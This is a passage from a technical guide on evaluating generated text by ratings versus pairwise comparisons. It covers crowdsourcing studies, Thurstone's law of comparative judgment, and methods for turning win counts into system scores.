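The picture descriptions show most clearly how differently people use a scale. Workers rated them with an unmarked slider that ran from worst to best, and their clarity ratings varied more from worker to worker than from system to system. Belz and Kow measured this with F ratios, which divide the variation between groups by the variation within them, and found 13.1 for workers and 6.4 for systems. When workers compared texts instead, the ratios were 1.3 for workers and 46.5 for systems. Much of the change follows from the format, because a worker who gives high marks to everything can't do so in a comparison, where favoring one text counts against the other.

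*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) tested a mixture of rating and comparison. CrowdFlower workers judged 100 texts from each of three systems, with three workers per text. One method used a six-point Likert scale. Another, called magnitude estimation, had workers score each text against a reference text with a fixed score, so a text that seemed twice as good got twice the score. The new method, also called RankME, added a ranking of the three systems' texts.

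When workers judged each criterion in a separate task, agreement on overall quality, measured by intraclass correlation (1 again means perfect agreement), rose from 0.41 with the Likert scale to 0.60 with magnitude estimation and 0.68 with RankME. Agreement on naturalness rose from 0.12 to 0.27 and 0.42. On informativeness the methods hardly differed (0.78 to 0.82). Most of the gain for overall quality therefore came from the reference text and the open-ended scale, and ranking the texts added less.

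Asking about each criterion separately mattered at least as much as the choice of method. When workers judged all three criteria on one screen, agreement on overall quality fell to 0.22 or less with every method, and the Likert scale had the highest agreement on informativeness, at 0.93. Novikova and colleagues also reduced the RankME scores to wins, losses and ties and ranked the systems with TrueSkill, a rating program for games. The order of the three systems stayed the same, so the reduction lost no important information in this case.

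#### Ratings against plain choices

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested the plain question of which text is better, which neither of the earlier experiments did. It used 800 German-to-English translations of sentences from talks. Sixteen students rated the translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others saw them as 400 pairs and chose the better translation in each pair or "no preference". Some items appeared twice to check whether people agreed with their own earlier judgments.

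Agreement between people was almost identical, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. People were more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but with so few people the difference was not significant. They also found comparisons slightly easier, scoring them 5.7 out of 10 for ease, against 4.8 for ratings.

Agreement became higher for ratings than for comparisons when Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating and divided by that person's spread. This corrects for strict and lenient raters and for different ranges, and it raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. Comparisons have no equivalent correction. They then dropped the people who were least consistent with themselves, and agreement reached 0.51 among the remaining eight raters and 0.39 among the remaining five people who compared. When they instead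 removed the most disputed translations, agreement was higher for comparisons, at 0.35 against 0.32 for ratings.

The experiment shows that comparisons have no automatic advantage, and that a simple correction removes some of the differences in how people use a scale. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a later summary that gives only the figures of 0.51 and 0.39, goes too far in concluding that ratings are more reliable. Those figures come from only eight and five people. The researchers selected them with different cut-offs for each format, and corrected the ratings but not the choices.

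Kreutzer and colleagues had a second reason to favour ratings. They trained programs to predict the human judgments and used the predictions to improve a translation system. Programs trained on ratings raised the system's BLEU score by 1.1 points, and those trained on comparisons raised it by 0.8. A rating scores each translation separately, which may help a program learn from only 800 examples. Ranking a few systems is a different task, however, because it does not require predictions for new texts.

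In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) compared three formats for judging translations, with professional translators as judges. In the first, a translator reads one translation, highlights each error and labels its type and severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score. The second uses the same method but shows two translations side by side. In the third, the translator simply compares two translations on a five-point scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. The study used ten pairs of systems of similar quality, five translating from Chinese to English and five from English to German. The same three translators judged each text in every format.

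| | Errors in one translation | Errors, side by side | Simple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Seeing the translations side by side helped translators mark errors consistently. When two Chinese-to-English systems made the same mistake, translators marked it consistently only 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time, compared with 68% when they saw both together. For English to German, the figures were 45% and 79%. Marking a shared mistake in only one translation creates a false difference, which probably explains why separate error marking produced so few ties. But most of the gain in agreement came from combining error marking with comparison. Choosing the better translation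 without marking errors improved agreement by only 0.02 and 0.01.

The simple choice cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations. The formats favored different systems in only one of the ten pairs, and the simple choice showed no significant difference in that pair. Song and colleagues warn that simple choices may miss subtle differences because they produce many ties, but their own significance tests show little sign of this. At the usual 5% level, simple choices found a significant difference in eight of the ten pairs, and each kind of error marking did so in six.

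### Accuracy, speed and noise

Workers can agree and still be wrong, so a better test uses questions with known answers. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers. Only two involved judging written text. The others included tasks such as estimating people's ages from photographs. The researchers randomly assigned each worker either to enter a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and choose the one with the higher number. They then converted the entered numbers into choices by checking which item in each pair had received the higher number, and counted the mistakes in both groups.

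If people compared two items by privately giving each a number, the formats should have produced equally many mistakes. A longer version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), gives these figures:

| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, numbers turned into comparisons | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
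| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

For taglines and search results, which have no correct answers, "error" means disagreement between workers. In all five tasks with correct answers, comparisons were more accurate than numbers, though sometimes only slightly. The 2014 version reported a much larger difference for distances, with errors of 17% for comparisons and 46% for numbers. The only task in which numbers did slightly better was rating taglines, which is the task most like judging generated text. Comparisons were also faster in every task, but workers who see items in pairs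 probably have fewer answers to give, which may explain much of the time saved.

Fewer mistakes do not settle the matter, because a choice between two items contains less information than a number. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how noisy each format can be before the other becomes better. Suppose researchers spread n answers evenly over d items. If a worker's numbers vary around the true value with standard deviation σ(rating), the average squared error per item is

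σ(rating)² × d / n.

For comparisons under Thurstone's model, with noise σ(comparison), the corresponding worst-case error is

k × σ(comparison)² × d / n,

where k depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. Both errors shrink at the same rate as answers accumulate, so a larger budget or a different number of items does not favour either format. Comparisons win if σ(rating)² is more than k times σ(comparison)².

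The proof gives only a wide range for k, whose upper limit is never below 80, so it guarantees that comparisons are more accurate only if the variance of ratings is more than 80 times that of comparisons. In practice, comparisons can be more accurate at a much smaller ratio. Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each format and estimated the items' true values from their answers. The average squared error for distances was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with numerical answers, and for piano notes it was 0.44 and 0.51. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had been almost equally noisy, numerical answers had a slightly lower error, 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons gave a better ranking in all three tasks.

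The researchers recommend piloting both formats on a few items with known answers. Text quality has no known answers, but evaluators could instead show workers the same items twice in each format and see which format gives more consistent results.

Subjective judgments have no answer key, so Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) simulated the workers in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*. They wanted to find the best way to sort items into two groups, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. They gave each of 512 imaginary comments a true level of toxicity and created 100 workers with different opinions and different thresholds for calling a comment toxic. One method took a majority vote among three workers for each comment. The other had workers compare random pairs, scored the comments with the Elo system from chess, and labelled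 those with above-average scores as toxic.

Comparisons did better when workers' thresholds varied widely, as expected, because a comparison involves no threshold. When workers instead disagreed about how toxic each comment was, comparisons and majority voting performed equally well with equal numbers of judgments, and comparisons did better only with more judgments. Narimanzadeh and colleagues kept the votes at three per comment but let the number of comparisons grow to several times that. Comparisons did worse when workers could not tell fairly different comments apart. Neither method removed a prejudice that most workers shared, but majority voting exaggerated it.

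In the simulation, the number of random comparisons needed for a given accuracy also grew much more slowly than the number of possible pairs. For N items, it grew roughly as N log N, while the number of pairs grows as N squared. Going from 100 to 1,000 items would take about 15 times as many comparisons, rather than 100 times. The researchers found a similar pattern with real workers, who compared 41 Twitter conversations about climate change by how much the participants disagreed. They did not test with real workers whether comparisons were more accurate than votes.

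### Why the translation contest returned to ratings

The annual machine-translation contest run by the WMT conference has used both formats. Judges at first rated each translation for fluency and for how much of the meaning it preserved. In 2007 the organisers also had judges rank translations, and found that judges took longer and agreed less when rating than when ranking. According to WMT's 2016 overview, rankings were used every year through 2016, when 150 judges spent 939 hours ranking translations.

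That year the organisers also tried direct assessment, in which workers score one translation at a time from 0 to 100. In its 2016 slides on the trial, WMT called it a success overall. The scores correlated strongly with the rankings for every language pair and revealed almost as many significant differences between systems. The rankings had an advantage in that count because a judgment of one translation counted for every system that had produced an identical one, which was not yet done for direct scores. Crowd workers could judge all the translations into English, but too few were available for translations out of English, except those into Russian.

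Direct assessment became the standard method in 2017. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say the organisers chose it because it ranked the systems much as before and also measured how good each translation was, which a ranking cannot do. Ratings also avoid the need to compare more pairs as more teams enter. The switch is good evidence that ratings can match comparisons in a well-run contest, but it does not show that individual ratings are more reliable. According to Song and colleagues, direct assessment needs 15 or more judgments per item to be reliable.

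Rating also became less useful as the translation systems improved. Workers began to score good human translations below machine translations, which experts considered a mistake, and in 2021 the contest introduced error marking by professionals. Translation is also better suited to ratings than stories or chatbot advice are, because workers can check a sentence against its source or a reference and so have a clearer idea of what a perfect score means.

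### What a comparison leaves out

A choice between two texts does not show whether both are good or both are bad. Kreutzer and colleagues noticed this especially with ties, since "no preference" can mean two perfect translations or two useless ones. This matters little if the goal is only to pick the better system, but a hospital that wants to know whether any system writes safe discharge notes needs an absolute standard, such as ratings, error counts or comparisons with notes that doctors have already approved.

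A choice also leaves out the size of the difference. If two systems wrote identical texts, except that one always omitted the final full stop, careful workers might choose the other every time. That system would have the largest possible lead in win rate, although the difference is trivial. Conversely, a system that is slightly better on nine prompts and gives dangerous advice on the tenth would win 90% of its comparisons. Thurstone's method infers the distance between two systems from how consistently people prefer one of them, so that distance may not reflect how much the difference matters.

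Researchers can ask how much better the preferred text is, as Belz and Kow did with sliders. Like ratings, the answers depend on personal habits, since one worker's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", but the direction of the preference doesn't depend on those habits.

Seeing two texts together may also draw attention to the wrong differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested language models as judges, which were supposed to consider only how well each answer followed its instructions. In comparisons, they often favoured answers that were more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Separate scores changed much less when the researchers added such features. When two answers were equally good, the judges also tended to pick a winner instead of declaring a tie. People may react differently, but the preference for longer summaries in OpenAI's 2020 study suggests that such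 features can sway them too.

Some developers collect both kinds of judgment. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes an evaluation in which annotators saw two answers to the same prompt, scored each from 1 to 5, and could mark common faults. They then chose between the answers on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. A full evaluation used 800 prompts and about 65 annotators. Cohere ranked the models by win rate against a fixed competitor, counting ties as half a win, and found that accounting for the strength of preferences did not change the order. The separate scores can show whether a winning answer was good, but annotators who score with both answers in view are probably already comparing them.

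## Thurstone's model of a single judgment

Someone who compares the same two pieces of handwriting several times may not always choose the same one. Thurstone built his model on this inconsistency. He assumed that a piece makes a slightly different impression each time, and that the judge picks whichever piece makes the better impression at that moment. If the two pieces are close in quality, the judge's choice will change often, and if they are far apart, it will hardly ever change. How often the judge picks each piece therefore indicates how far apart they are in quality.

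### Deriving the law

Thurstone called each impression a "discriminal process." The term is deliberately vague, because the mathematics is the same whether the process is mental, neural or chemical. Only its position on the scale matters, which is called the perceived value and written U. Over many occasions, the perceived values of text i form a normal distribution. Its mean, μ(i), is the text's score. Its standard deviation, σ(i), is the text's spread, which is large if impressions of the text vary a lot.

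The judge prefers text i to text j when U(i) − U(j) is above zero. The difference between two such variables also follows a bell curve, with mean μ(i) − μ(j) and variance

σ(i,j)² = σ(i)² + σ(j)² − 2ρσ(i)σ(j),

where ρ is the correlation between the two impressions in the same judgment. Zero lies (μ(i) − μ(j)) / σ(i,j) standard deviations below the mean of this curve. The part of the curve above zero, which is the probability that i beats j, is therefore

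p(i,j) = Φ((μ(i) − μ(j)) / σ(i,j)).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

Suppose two texts have scores 1 apart, spreads of 1, and uncorrelated impressions. Then σ(i,j) is √2, and the better text wins Φ(1/√2) = 76% of the time. Thurstone gave reasons to expect correlation in either direction. A judge in a generous mood may see both texts as better than usual, which makes ρ positive, but an unusually fine text may also make the one beside it look worse, which makes ρ negative. With the same scores and spreads, the better text would win 84% of the time if ρ were 0.5 and only 72% if ρ were −0.5.

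Researchers know the win rate and want the distance, so they use the formula in reverse:

μ(i) − μ(j) = σ(i,j) × Φ⁻¹(p(i,j)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This is Thurstone's law of comparative judgment. In practice, the observed win rate takes the place of p(i,j).

### Why the method needs disagreement

If judges always prefer i to j, the win rate is 100% and the formula gives an infinite distance. A unanimous result shows that i is well above j but not how far above. When σ(i,j) is 1, leads of 4 and 40 both produce a win rate of practically 100%.

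Nearly unanimous results also give unstable estimates. In 200 judgments, going from 198 wins to 199 raises the estimated distance from 2.33 to 2.58. Near an even split, the same change takes about 20 extra wins, from 100 to 120. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone dropped win rates above 97% or below 3%.

The observer's inconsistency also provides the unit of measurement, which is the spread of the observer's impressions. Thurstone's *Psychophysical Analysis* illustrates this with an observer who learns to compare the brightness of lights. Practice reduces the spread of the observer's impressions without making either light look brighter, so the observer identifies the brighter light more often. The difference between the lights is therefore larger after practice when measured in units of that spread.

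No one can observe perceived values directly, so the assumption that they follow a normal curve needs some justification. Thurstone defined the scale as the one on which each specimen's perceived values are normal. You can always stretch and squeeze a scale until this is true of one specimen, so the test is whether the same scale works for all of them. Thurstone proposed measuring the distance between two specimens by comparing both with a third, then with a fourth, and so on, to see whether the distance stays the same. The normal curve fit most of his experiments reasonably well, though it did not fit some stimuli. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, he suggested trying other curves where the normal one fails.

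### The five cases

The full law has too many unknowns to be usable. Each pair of specimens supplies one win rate, but it also has its own correlation, so there are always more unknowns than win rates. Thurstone described five cases that simplify the problem:

| Case | Judges | Correlation between impressions | Spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One person, who judges each pair many times | The same for every pair | May differ |
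| II | Many people, who each judge every pair once | The same for every pair | May differ |
| III | As in Case II | Zero | May differ |
| IV | As in Case II | Zero | Differ only slightly |
| V | As in Case II | Zero | Equal |

Case I needs at least five specimens, which give ten win rates for nine unknowns. Case III needs at least four, which give six win rates for six unknowns. Case IV replaces σ(i,j) with 0.707 × (σ(i) + σ(j)), which let people calculating by hand avoid squares and square roots. The approximation is good. For spreads of 1 and 1.5, it gives 1.77 instead of the exact 1.80.

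Thurstone expected Case IV to be the most useful. He considered Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test. Case V nevertheless became the most popular version. Tsukida and Gupta point out that it requires equal correlations, which need not be zero. For example, a judge's generous mood is compatible with Case V if it raises the correlation equally for every pair.

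#### From one judge to many

In Case I, which has a single judge, the spread describes how much that person's impressions vary. In Case II, many judges answer once each, so the spread also includes lasting differences of opinion between them. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer labels to appear beside points, uses a single normal distribution for both kinds of variation.

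Variation in each worker's choices and differences between workers can produce the same win rate. If system i wins 70% of its judgments against system j, every worker might choose i seven times out of ten, or 70% of workers might always choose i while the rest always choose j. The score is the same in both cases, although in the second a company might do better to offer both systems.

Normality is also a stronger assumption for a group of judges. The scale is defined so that one judge's responses are normally distributed, but different people's opinions may not be normally distributed on that scale. Thurstone thought it safe to assume that they are, unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimen.

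Thurstone tested the assumption on 239 students at the University of Chicago, a group he deliberately left mixed in religion and family origin. They saw all 210 pairs of 21 nationalities and races and marked which of the two they would rather associate with. Win rates calculated from the Case V scores differed from the observed ones by three percentage points on average. Some of that difference was noise, since win rates for 21 repeated pairs changed by about two points within the same questionnaire. The difference was largest for Jews, at six points. About 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice was common among the others, so Thurstone suspected that opinions of Jews had an unusually wide spread or even formed two clusters. The model can therefore fit well on average but poorly for a competitor about which judges strongly disagree.

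### From win rates to distances

Under Case V, σ(i,j) is the same for every pair, so researchers can set it to 1. The distance between two systems is then Φ⁻¹ of the win rate. The last column shows the same distances in the unit of Thurstone's 1927 law, the spread of a single specimen. In that unit, σ(i,j) is √2, so the distances are 1.41 times as large.

| Win rate | Score difference, σ(i,j) = 1 | Score difference, each spread = 1 |
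|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 84% | 0.99 | 1.41 |
| 91% | 1.34 | 1.90 |

Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.25 to the lead, while raising it from 84% to 91% adds 0.35. This stretching solves the earlier problem of adding win rates. If one system wins 80% against a second, which wins 80% against a third, each lead is 0.84. The first system's lead over the third is then 1.68, which corresponds to a win rate of 95% rather than an impossible 110%.

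Another check uses the invented systems X, Y and Z. X won 55% of its comparisons with Y, a lead of 0.13, and Y won 75% of its comparisons with Z, a lead of 0.67. The leads add up to 0.80, so X should win 79% of its comparisons with Z, close to the 80% it won. Distances from real data rarely add up exactly, so the next section describes how to find the scores that best fit all the counts.

### What varies when systems write texts

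Thurstone's judges saw the same sheets of handwriting every time. A text system writes something new for each prompt, so each judgment depends on a randomly drawn prompt, output and judge. *Models of Translation Competitions* (Hopkins and May, 2013) separates the quality of the output from the judge's error. In its example, a system with an average quality of 0.4 produces a translation of quality 0.2, and a system with an average of −0.6 produces one of −0.3. The judge's errors turn these into perceived values of 0.35 and −0.42. The judge declares a tie only when the difference is below 0.5, and here it is 0.77, so the first system wins.

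*Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme, 2014) sets the model's standard deviations at 0.5 for output quality and 1.0 for the judge's error. The variance of the difference is then 2 × (0.25 + 1) = 2.5. Over many judgments, the first system would win 62%, lose 17% and tie the rest. Judges' errors account for four-fifths of the variance, but this share follows from values the researchers chose in advance rather than measured from real judges.

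A prompt affects the difference between the two outputs if it suits one system better than the other, but not if it is difficult and makes both outputs equally worse.

#### When a lead varies from prompt to prompt

Suppose that system i's lead over system j varies across prompts with mean δ and variance ω². Workers and the luck of the sampled outputs add judging noise with mean 0 and variance 1. System i wins when its lead on the prompt plus the noise is above zero. If the two are normal and independent, their sum is normal with mean δ and variance 1 + ω², so the overall win rate is

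Φ(δ / √(1 + ω²)).

With δ = 0.5 and no variation between prompts, system i wins Φ(0.5) = 69% of its judgments against j. With variation of ω = 1 between prompts, it wins Φ(0.5/1.41) = Φ(0.35) = 64%. Its average lead is still 0.5, but j is better on 31% of prompts. Converting the 64% into a distance gives 0.35 instead of 0.5.

The same shrinkage occurs in medical statistics. Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, studied trials with yes-or-no outcomes whose analysis omits relevant differences between patients. In a model that uses Φ, normally distributed differences shrink the estimated treatment effect by the same kind of factor. Neither random assignment nor a larger trial prevents this. Similarly, collecting more judgments makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centered near 0.35 instead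 of 0.5. The value 0.35 correctly describes the overall win rate, but it is not the average lead in units of judging noise.

#### Scores depend on the prompts and the workers

Hopkins and May argue that it makes no sense to ask which of two translation systems is better without saying which texts and judges matter. In one of their examples, one system is excellent on travel documents but terrible on news, and its rival is fairly good at both. Suppose the first system leads by 1 on travel documents and trails by 0.5 on news. It then wins 84% of judgments on travel and 31% on news. If the test set has equal numbers of travel and news texts, it wins 57% overall and gets the higher score. If 80% of the texts are news, it wins only 42% and gets the lower score.

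The choice of workers matters in the same way, and careless workers also bring scores closer together. If a fifth of the judgments are random clicks, a true win rate of 84% is observed as 77%, and the estimated lead falls from 1 to 0.75. The range of scores in a study is therefore hard to interpret. Thurstone suggested that a group whose scores for nationalities covered a narrow range would be more tolerant than one with a wide range. But a narrow range could also come from careless answers, or from strong but opposing prejudices within the group.

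### Systems with unequal spreads

Case V is riskier when some systems are much more consistent than others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, with spreads in the proportions 1, 1.5 and 2.25. B's score is 1 above A's, and C's is 1.5 above B's. Because the spreads grow along with the gaps, B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time. Case V would therefore make the two gaps equal, although the second is 1.5 times the first. The error would be hard to notice, because Case V predicts that C beats A 87% of the time and the correct figure is 84% to 85%.

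Text systems can be uneven in a more lopsided way. Imagine a steady system S and an erratic system E. E leads S by 1 on 90% of prompts, but on the other 10% it fails so badly that it loses to any opponent. There is also a weak system, 2 points below S, and a strong one, 1 point above it. With judging noise of 1, the win rates are:

| Opponent | S wins | E wins | Score for E if S is at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
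| Weak system | 98% | 90% | −0.7 |
| S | – | 76% | 0.7 |
| Strong system | 16% | 45% | 0.9 |

E wins less often than S against the weak system, because E sometimes fails and loses judgments that S would win. E wins more often than S against the strong system, because E's best outputs are as good as the strong system's. No single Case V score for E can reproduce all three results. Case III would help by giving E a larger spread, which moves its win rates towards 50%, but it would still use a symmetrical bell curve to describe E's asymmetrical quality.

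In 1932, Thurstone, in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, compared Cases III and V on real data. He asked 250 Chicago high-school pupils which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, for all 78 pairs of 13 groups. To estimate the spreads, he used the fact that a competitor with a large spread has win rates closer to 50%, so its converted win rates vary less from opponent to opponent. If V(k) is the standard deviation of competitor k's converted win rates, its spread is approximately

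σ(k) = a / V(k) − 1,

where the constant a makes the average spread equal to 1.

The win rates predicted under Case V were off by 3.6 percentage points on average, and those under Case III by 2.5. Some improvement was inevitable, because Case III has twelve more adjustable numbers. Its remaining error was close to what chance alone would produce, which is about two points on average for a win rate of 80% among 250 pupils. The largest average error under Case V was 5.8 points, again for Jews, the group about whom the pupils' opinions varied most. The assumption of equal spreads was therefore tolerable for most of the groups but poor for this one.

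Thurstone also suggested a quick check of Case V by plotting one competitor's converted win rates against another's, opponent by opponent. If the points lie near a straight line with a slope of 1, the spreads are about equal and Case V is adequate. Otherwise he recommended Case III, though he warned that its estimates of the spreads are rough.

Computers have since made the more general cases practical. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses Case III, fitting a separate mean and variance to each option, to analyse the choices language models make between outcomes. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also allows for correlations. It analyses 1,374,996 comparisons of 129 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, using a logistic curve in place of the normal one. Fitting all the spreads and correlations would have required 8,385 numbers, more than the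 3,455 pairs of chatbots compared in the data, so the paper uses a simplified structure.

Even with so many votes, researchers cannot uniquely determine the separate spreads and correlations. Once they fix the unit, they can determine only the variance of each difference, σ(i,j)². An unusually large variance could mean that a chatbot is erratic, or that its performance is less correlated with that of its rivals. Ameli and colleagues found that allowing for these variances and correlations affected the rankings more than any other modelling choice, but how they handled ties improved the fit more. The top chatbots kept similar positions under all the models they compared, and most of the changes were further down the list.

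## Turning win counts into system scores

Thurstone's law converts one win rate into the distance between two systems. Three systems give three distances, which are rarely exactly consistent with each other, and ten systems give 45. Researchers therefore look for the scores that best fit all the results. The oldest method averages the distances and needs only a table of the normal curve. The alternative, maximum likelihood, needs a computer but handles uneven data better.

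### A worked example

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, compete with the human references, R. Each pair of competitors meets on 100 prompts, and one worker judges each pair of texts, without ties. The 600 judgments give this count matrix:

| Preferred | over A | over B | over C | over R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 38 | 30 | 16 |
| B | 62 | – | 36 | 29 |
| C | 70 | 64 | – | 42 |
| R | 84 | 71 | 58 | – |

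The first step is to apply Φ⁻¹ to every win rate, which gives a distance in units where σ(i,j) is 1. B's 62% against A becomes 0.31, and A's 38% against B becomes −0.31. The second step is to average each row, including the zero for the competitor's distance from itself. The last step is to subtract R's average from every row's average, which puts R at zero. The table's entries are rounded, but the calculations use the unrounded figures.

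| | from A | from B | from C | from R | Row average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.31 | −0.52 | −0.99 | −0.46 | −0.89 |
| B | 0.31 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.59 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.17 | −0.27 |
| R | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |

The zeros matter. Dividing by three instead of four would stretch every gap by a third.

Researchers can check the scores by turning them back into win rates. For example, C's score is 0.63 above A's, so C should win Φ(0.63) = 73% of its comparisons with A.

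| | Observed win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 62% | 62.0% |
| C over A | 70% | 73.4% |
| R over A | 84% | 81.4% |
| C over B | 64% | 62.6% |
| R over B | 71% | 72.2% |
| R over C | 58% | 60.5% |

The predicted win rates differ from the observed ones by 1.9 percentage points on average. With 100 judgments per pair, chance alone typically moves an observed win rate by four or five points, so these differences give no reason to doubt the model.

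However, a close match is weaker evidence than it looks. R Documentation's *Thurstone Case V scaling*, the manual page for a program that does this calculation, includes an example with 100 random rankings of five items. The fit is almost perfect by the program's measure, even though the data are meaningless. The measure compares the squared errors with the squared win rates, and random data produce win rates near 50%, which are easy to predict. In the earlier example with four competitors, giving them all the same score would produce a fit of nearly 0.9 out of 1.

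### Why the averages are the best fit

The distances in the example contradict one another slightly. B leads A by 0.31 and C leads B by 0.36, which should put C about 0.66 ahead of A, but the direct comparisons give only 0.52. No set of scores can match all three figures. Least squares chooses the scores that make the squared mismatches as small as possible in total. If D(i,j) is the distance calculated from a win rate, the quantity to minimise is

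Σ (D(i,j) − (μ(i) − μ(j)))²,

added up over all pairs. At the minimum, a small change in any score makes no difference to the total. For n competitors, this condition gives

n × μ(i) − Σ μ(j) = Σ D(i,j),

where both sums run over every competitor j. If the scores average zero, the middle term disappears, and μ(i) is the sum of row i divided by n. That is the row average.

Thurstone had used the averages without this justification. Mosteller (1951) supplied the proof in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, though he thought the psychologist Paul Horst might have known the result before him.

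The averages also combine direct and indirect evidence sensibly. C's lead over A in the final scores is

½ × 0.52 + ¼ × 0.66 + ¼ × 0.79 = 0.63.

The first figure comes from their direct comparisons, the second from how each did against B, and the third from how each did against R. Each indirect figure gets half the weight of the direct one because it depends on two noisy win rates instead of one.

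Mosteller's reservation about the method was that it fits the distances, when researchers want to reproduce the win rates. He tried two alternatives that fitted the win rates more directly, but the results differed too little to be worth the extra work.

### When averaging fails

Row averages are the least-squares solution only if workers have compared every pair. Suppose they never compared A with R. A's row would be missing its worst result and R's row its best, and averaging the remaining entries would put A only 0.53 below R. Yet A trails R by 0.86 if we add the distances through B, and by 0.73 if we go through C. The least-squares solution puts the gap at 0.79, but to find it, researchers have to solve the equations together instead of averaging each row.

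Unequal counts cause a different problem, because the method treats distances based on 20 judgments and on 200 as equally reliable. Of the first section's invented systems X, Y and Z, X met Z only 20 times, while the other pairs had 200 judgments each. If X had by chance won only 12 of those 20 instead of 16, the row averages would put Y ahead of X by 0.06, even though X won most of the 200 direct judgments between them.

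Unanimous results cause the worst failure. If R had won all 100 comparisons with A, the distance between them would be infinite, which would make both row averages infinite. Mosteller reports that researchers usually left out distances beyond about 2, which corresponds to a win rate of 98%. Tsukida and Gupta object that this throws away important information, since a unanimous result is strong evidence that one competitor is better.

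### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimates the scores from the judgments instead of the distances. For any proposed scores, Thurstone's model gives the probability of each judgment. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, the probability of all the judgments if the proposed scores were true. The method picks the scores that maximize the likelihood.

A product of 600 probabilities is too small to handle conveniently, so researchers maximise its logarithm:

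L = Σ C(i,j) × log Φ(μ(i) − μ(j)).

The sum includes each pair twice, once for i's wins and once for j's. The formula uses only differences between scores, so researchers must fix one score, or the average of all scores, at zero.

In the example, if all four competitors had the same score, each judgment would have a probability of one half, and L would be 600 × log 0.5 = −415.9. The best scores raise it to −365.8. With R's score fixed at zero, the best scores are −0.88 for A, −0.58 for B and −0.26 for C, all within about 0.01 of the least-squares scores. The two methods agree closely here because workers judged every pair equally often and no result was lopsided.

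With only two systems, maximum likelihood gives exactly the distance in Thurstone's law. With more than two, no formula gives the scores directly, so a program starts from a guess and adjusts them until L stops rising. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a comparison of language models, describes a program that does this for the Bradley–Terry model, centring the scores on zero and then searching for the maximum with a standard optimiser.

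#### Why the search finds the right answer

L is concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere, so it has no lower peaks where a hill-climbing program could get stuck. A program that keeps climbing will reach the top if there is one.

The concavity comes from the normal curve. The logarithm of the curve's height is a downward-opening parabola, which is concave, and Tsukida and Gupta prove that the logarithm of Φ, the area under the curve, is concave too. Each term of L applies log Φ to the difference between two scores and multiplies the result by a nonnegative count. Both steps preserve concavity, and so does adding the terms together.

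#### How pairs get their weight

Maximum likelihood gives more influence to pairs with more judgments. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) illustrates this by plotting the likelihood of each possible distance for a pair with a 75% win rate. The curve narrows as the number of judgments grows. With few judgments, many distances are plausible, so the other pairs can easily shift the estimate. A pair that workers never compared contributes nothing, so missing pairs need no special treatment.

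In the unlucky version of the X, Y and Z example, maximum likelihood keeps X ahead of Y by 0.08, because the 200 direct judgments outweigh the 20 between X and Z.

One judgment between evenly matched systems carries about five times as much information about the distance between them as one between systems that split their judgments 98 to 2. Mosteller knew that a better method would account for these differences in reliability, but in 1951 he found the calculations "unmercifully extensive."

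### When scores run off to infinity

Tsukida and Gupta recommend maximum likelihood partly because, they say, it avoids the problem of unanimous results. A zero in the count matrix adds nothing to L, and they argue that the other results keep the scores finite, which is often but not always true.

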